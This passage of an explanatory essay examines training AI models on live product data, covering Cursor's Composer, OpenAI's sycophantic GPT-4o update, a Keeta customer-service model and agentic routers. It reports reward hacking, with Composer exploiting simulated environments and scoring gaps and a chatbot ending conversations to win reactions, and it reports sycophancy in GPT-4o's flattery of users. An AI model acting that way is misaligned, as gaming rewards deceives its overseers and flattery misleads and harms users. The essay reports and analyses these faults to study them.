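Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more ways to exploit errors in its reward, since every part of the product's data collection becomes a possible target. But they argue that the model is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users object because they want working software, so each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report.

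Cassano's experience supports part of this argument. Composer sometimes recognizes that it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks to earn more reward. It can do this because the simulated environment differs from the real one, and training on real sessions removes that difference.

The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. This is plausible for faults that users notice. A broken tool call leaves the task unfinished, and the user complains or tries again. Users may have exposed this fault in Composer, but Cursor was discarding the examples with broken calls, so the model could not learn from them until staff changed the data.

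Faults that users can't see are a harder case. Suppose an edit makes a login page work but also lets strangers read other people's accounts. The user tries the page and keeps the edit, so the model gets the full reward. If edits without security checks are also quicker to write, training will favor them. Feedback from more users wouldn't help, because they would approve the same fault.

Users may also like a fault, in which case their reactions actively encourage it. OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o in 2025.

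### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

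OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which it weights and combines. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's disclosure is a rare public confirmation that such ratings have served as a reward for ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A reward can have this effect and still be useful. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Thumbs ratings could still improve the model on most other questions, as OpenAI says they often do.

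Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The company judges such tests by thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. These measures are so similar to the new reward that they were unlikely to reveal a fault the reward encouraged. Users probably did like the model, but the test didn't measure whether its replies were good for them.

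Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. Its other tests looked good and users had reacted positively, so it went ahead.

The fault became clear within days of the full release, after OpenAI monitored usage, user feedback and other signals. This partly supports Cursor's argument, because wide use revealed a problem that earlier tests had missed. But people had to interpret the feedback and decide that the approval was misleading. During the two days of monitoring, an automatic system with a five-hour cycle could have retrained the model nine more times on the same kind of ratings.

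OpenAI's explanation is tentative. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and the company says each change may have contributed. It has not reported results for versions that left out one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a controlled test on a live chatbot whose users could mark a message with a "love" reaction. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the reward model's scores no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight. They randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which received at least a million prompts. More weight produced more love reactions, so by that count alone the version with the heaviest weight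 looked best. But when the researchers read the replies, they found that this version had begun to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to a friendly goodbye. Because the versions differed in the weight on one reward, this experiment links a fault to a reward much more closely than OpenAI's account does.

OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users tire of flattery, but it would help less if a user stays happy with a chatbot that encourages a harmful plan. OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over concerns about behavior even when the A/B results look good. These changes address the problem more directly because they don't depend on users disliking the behavior.

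### Learning from diagnosed failures

A developer can also examine what went wrong in a conversation without turning the user's reaction into a reward. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for customer service at Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. The team wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own 31-billion-parameter model, built from Google's open model Gemma 4. They decided against using satisfaction ratings as a reward because most customers don't leave one, and those who do may be judging a late courier or cold food. These are examples of the selective and confounded feedback described earlier.

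Jiang and colleagues began by training the model to imitate GPT-5.4's logged conversations. They removed conversations with visible faults and balanced the rest across regions and types of problem, since one type had made up 37.8% of an early sample. Imitation raised the share of simulated cases that the model handled correctly from 79.0% to 93.0%. However, an inspection confirmed faults in 6.42% of the same simulated conversations, compared with 5.59% before the training and 4.60% for GPT-5.4. They attribute the remaining faults to situations that arise only once the model acts for itself and so aren't covered by its predecessor's log.

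The model then went into service alongside GPT-5.4 and learned from its own failures. The process has four stages:

1. An outside AI model inspects the conversations without seeing which model wrote them or how earlier checks scored them. It analyzes the most suspicious ones in depth, along with some borderline cases and a sample of rare or apparently harmless ones, so that it can discover new kinds of failure. An independent reviewer must confirm each fault.
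2. The system works out what caused the fault. If a tool returned the wrong order or the company's instructions were unclear, staff repair that part. Otherwise the model might learn to work around a broken tool.
3. If the model was at fault, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision and writes the smallest repair that the model could have justified at that moment. Suppose a tool had reported only that an order was "not picked up", and the model told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The repair may remove that claim, but it may not add a delivery status that the system learned later. Another check must approve the repair.
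4. The developers train the model on the repaired decisions and test the new version. They release it only if its combined test score is at least as high as the old version's, a live comparison supports it and a person approves.

Without the restriction on repairs, the model would imitate someone who knew more than it does, and might learn to state delivery times it had no way of knowing.

The table shows the results after imitation and after each of five rounds of this process. Satisfaction is the share of ratings of four or five stars, compared with GPT-5.4's share over the same days.

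| Version | Simulated cases handled correctly | Simulated conversations with a confirmed fault | Difference in satisfaction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 |
| Round 1 | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 |
| Round 2 | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 |
| Round 3 | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 |
| Round 4 | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 |
| Round 5 | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.60% | – |

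The last two differences in satisfaction could easily be due to chance, so the new model matched GPT-5.4 but did not clearly beat it. Satisfaction fell further behind in round 1 even though confirmed faults had dropped by a third. The early periods had few ratings, so this may also be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat the inspection score as a substitute for customers' experience.

Comparing both models over the same days removes much of the effect of busy weeks or policy changes. Engineers also improved the surrounding software between rounds. Both models received these changes, so Jiang and colleagues reason that the comparison was unaffected, but a software fix could help one model more than the other. If Keeta had kept using the version trained only by imitation for a small share of traffic, it could have measured how much the later rounds added.

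Later rounds also can't correct for any type of fault the inspection overlooks, because the same procedure finds failures for training and scores the new versions, although it uses separate conversations for each. The model won't learn to avoid such a fault, and its score won't fall because of it. Jiang and colleagues describe the rate of confirmed faults as a lower bound and have not yet reported how well it agrees with human judgments.

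### How simpler training collapsed

The last round used 280 repaired decisions. For each one, the model writes its own new reply at the point of the mistake. A frozen copy of the same model acts as a teacher and also sees the diagnosis and the repair. At each token of the reply, training compares the two models' probabilities for the next token:

loss = Σᵥ q(v) × [ln q(v) − ln p(v)]

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's. The sum covers the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, and a negative total counts as zero. Suppose the reply has reached "your order is", and the teacher gives "waiting" 90% and "cooking" 10%, while the student gives them 30% and 70%. The loss is about 0.79. Where the diagnosis makes no difference, the two models give nearly the same probabilities and the loss is close to zero, so training mostly changes the tokens that the diagnosis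 affects.

Jiang and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones that train on fixed texts, using the same starting model, repairs and training budget. A model trained to imitate the written repairs began to issue tool calls without stopping and failed a basic check on a single case. A model trained with DPO, which paired each repair with the original mistake, transferred customers to a human in its first reply and handled 15.1% of simulated cases correctly, down from 95.2%.

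The inspection confirmed faults in 1.88% of this model's conversations, slightly fewer than for the version that Keeta released. A model that immediately passes customers on makes few decisions, so it has few chances to make a mistake. Composer exploited a similar gap in scoring by asking questions. Jiang and colleagues avoided releasing the model because their combined score averages the share of cases handled correctly and the share without a confirmed fault. The model scored 56.6, compared with 96.1 for the released version.

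They explain the collapse by the small number of repairs. Training on a fixed text makes the model fit every word, including wording unrelated to the mistake, and a few hundred texts do little to preserve its behavior elsewhere. The comparison shows that a small set of correct, carefully checked examples can ruin a working model, but not that fixed texts always fail. Ordinary imitation had worked at the start, with about fifty times as much data, and a lower learning rate or a mixture with older data might have prevented the collapse.

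### Whether routers repeat their predecessors' mistakes

Some products use logs to learn which model to choose for a task. *Agentic Routing* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that picks a language model for each step of an agent's work. It might use a cheap model to rename a file and an expensive one to find an obscure bug. Later routers train on records that each include the situation, the chosen model, the result and the cost.

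*Agentic Routing* argues that a new router can train on the old router's logs without copying its mistakes, because it learns from the results of the old router's choices instead of imitating them. If the old router gave a difficult task to a weak model and the task failed, the new router can learn from that record to avoid the same choice. Tests and other checks determine whether a task succeeded, so the recorded result doesn't depend on the old router's own judgment.

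This argument works for choices that visibly fail, but a router can also waste money on choices that succeed. Suppose it always sends simple database repairs to a model that costs 50 cents and fixes them all. A five-cent model would have fixed them too, but the router never tried it. The log contains only successes, so the successor can't learn from it that the choice was wasteful. Even after a failure, the log doesn't show which other model would have succeeded.

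*Agentic Routing* recognizes that learning from results requires more than storing them. It lists five conditions and proposes ways to meet each one.

| Condition | What the data must provide | Proposed methods |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Results from alternative models in similar situations | Try a stronger model when the router is uncertain; replay some tasks with other models |
| Control of selection bias | A correction for the old router's preferences | Store the probability of each choice and reweight the results |
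| Variation in results | Informative successes and failures | Keep a strong and varied set of models |
| Credit assignment | A link between each choice and the final result of a long task | Store every step, intermediate checks and changes in cost |
| Reliable checks | Results that remain informative when some labels are wrong | Combine several checks and audit the most important groups of cases |

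Some of these methods have gaps. When a router is confident but wrong, it will not trigger the trials meant for uncertain cases, so the developer also needs to replay a random sample of tasks. Reweighting with stored probabilities can't recover results for models that the router never chose. Combining several checks helps little if they all miss the same fault, such as a security hole in code that passes its tests.

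Replaying a logged task with a different model is easier for a router than for a chatbot. A developer can copy a software project, have another model attempt the same repair, and run the same tests without exposing a user to the result. Chatbot logs don't show how a user would have reacted to a different reply, and developers can't replay the conversation to find out. Of the products described here, routers for tasks with reliable automatic checks therefore have the best chance of filling the gaps in their predecessors' logs.

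The published experiments show that routing can save money. On PinchBench, a set of practical tasks for agents, the router scored 93.1 and cost two cents per task, while always using Claude Opus 4.8 in the same software scored 94.3 and cost 16 cents. On a set of difficult research questions, the scores were almost equal and the router cost 43% less. Neither experiment compared a router trained on logs with the router that had produced them, so the claim that successors don't repeat their predecessors' mistakes is still untested.
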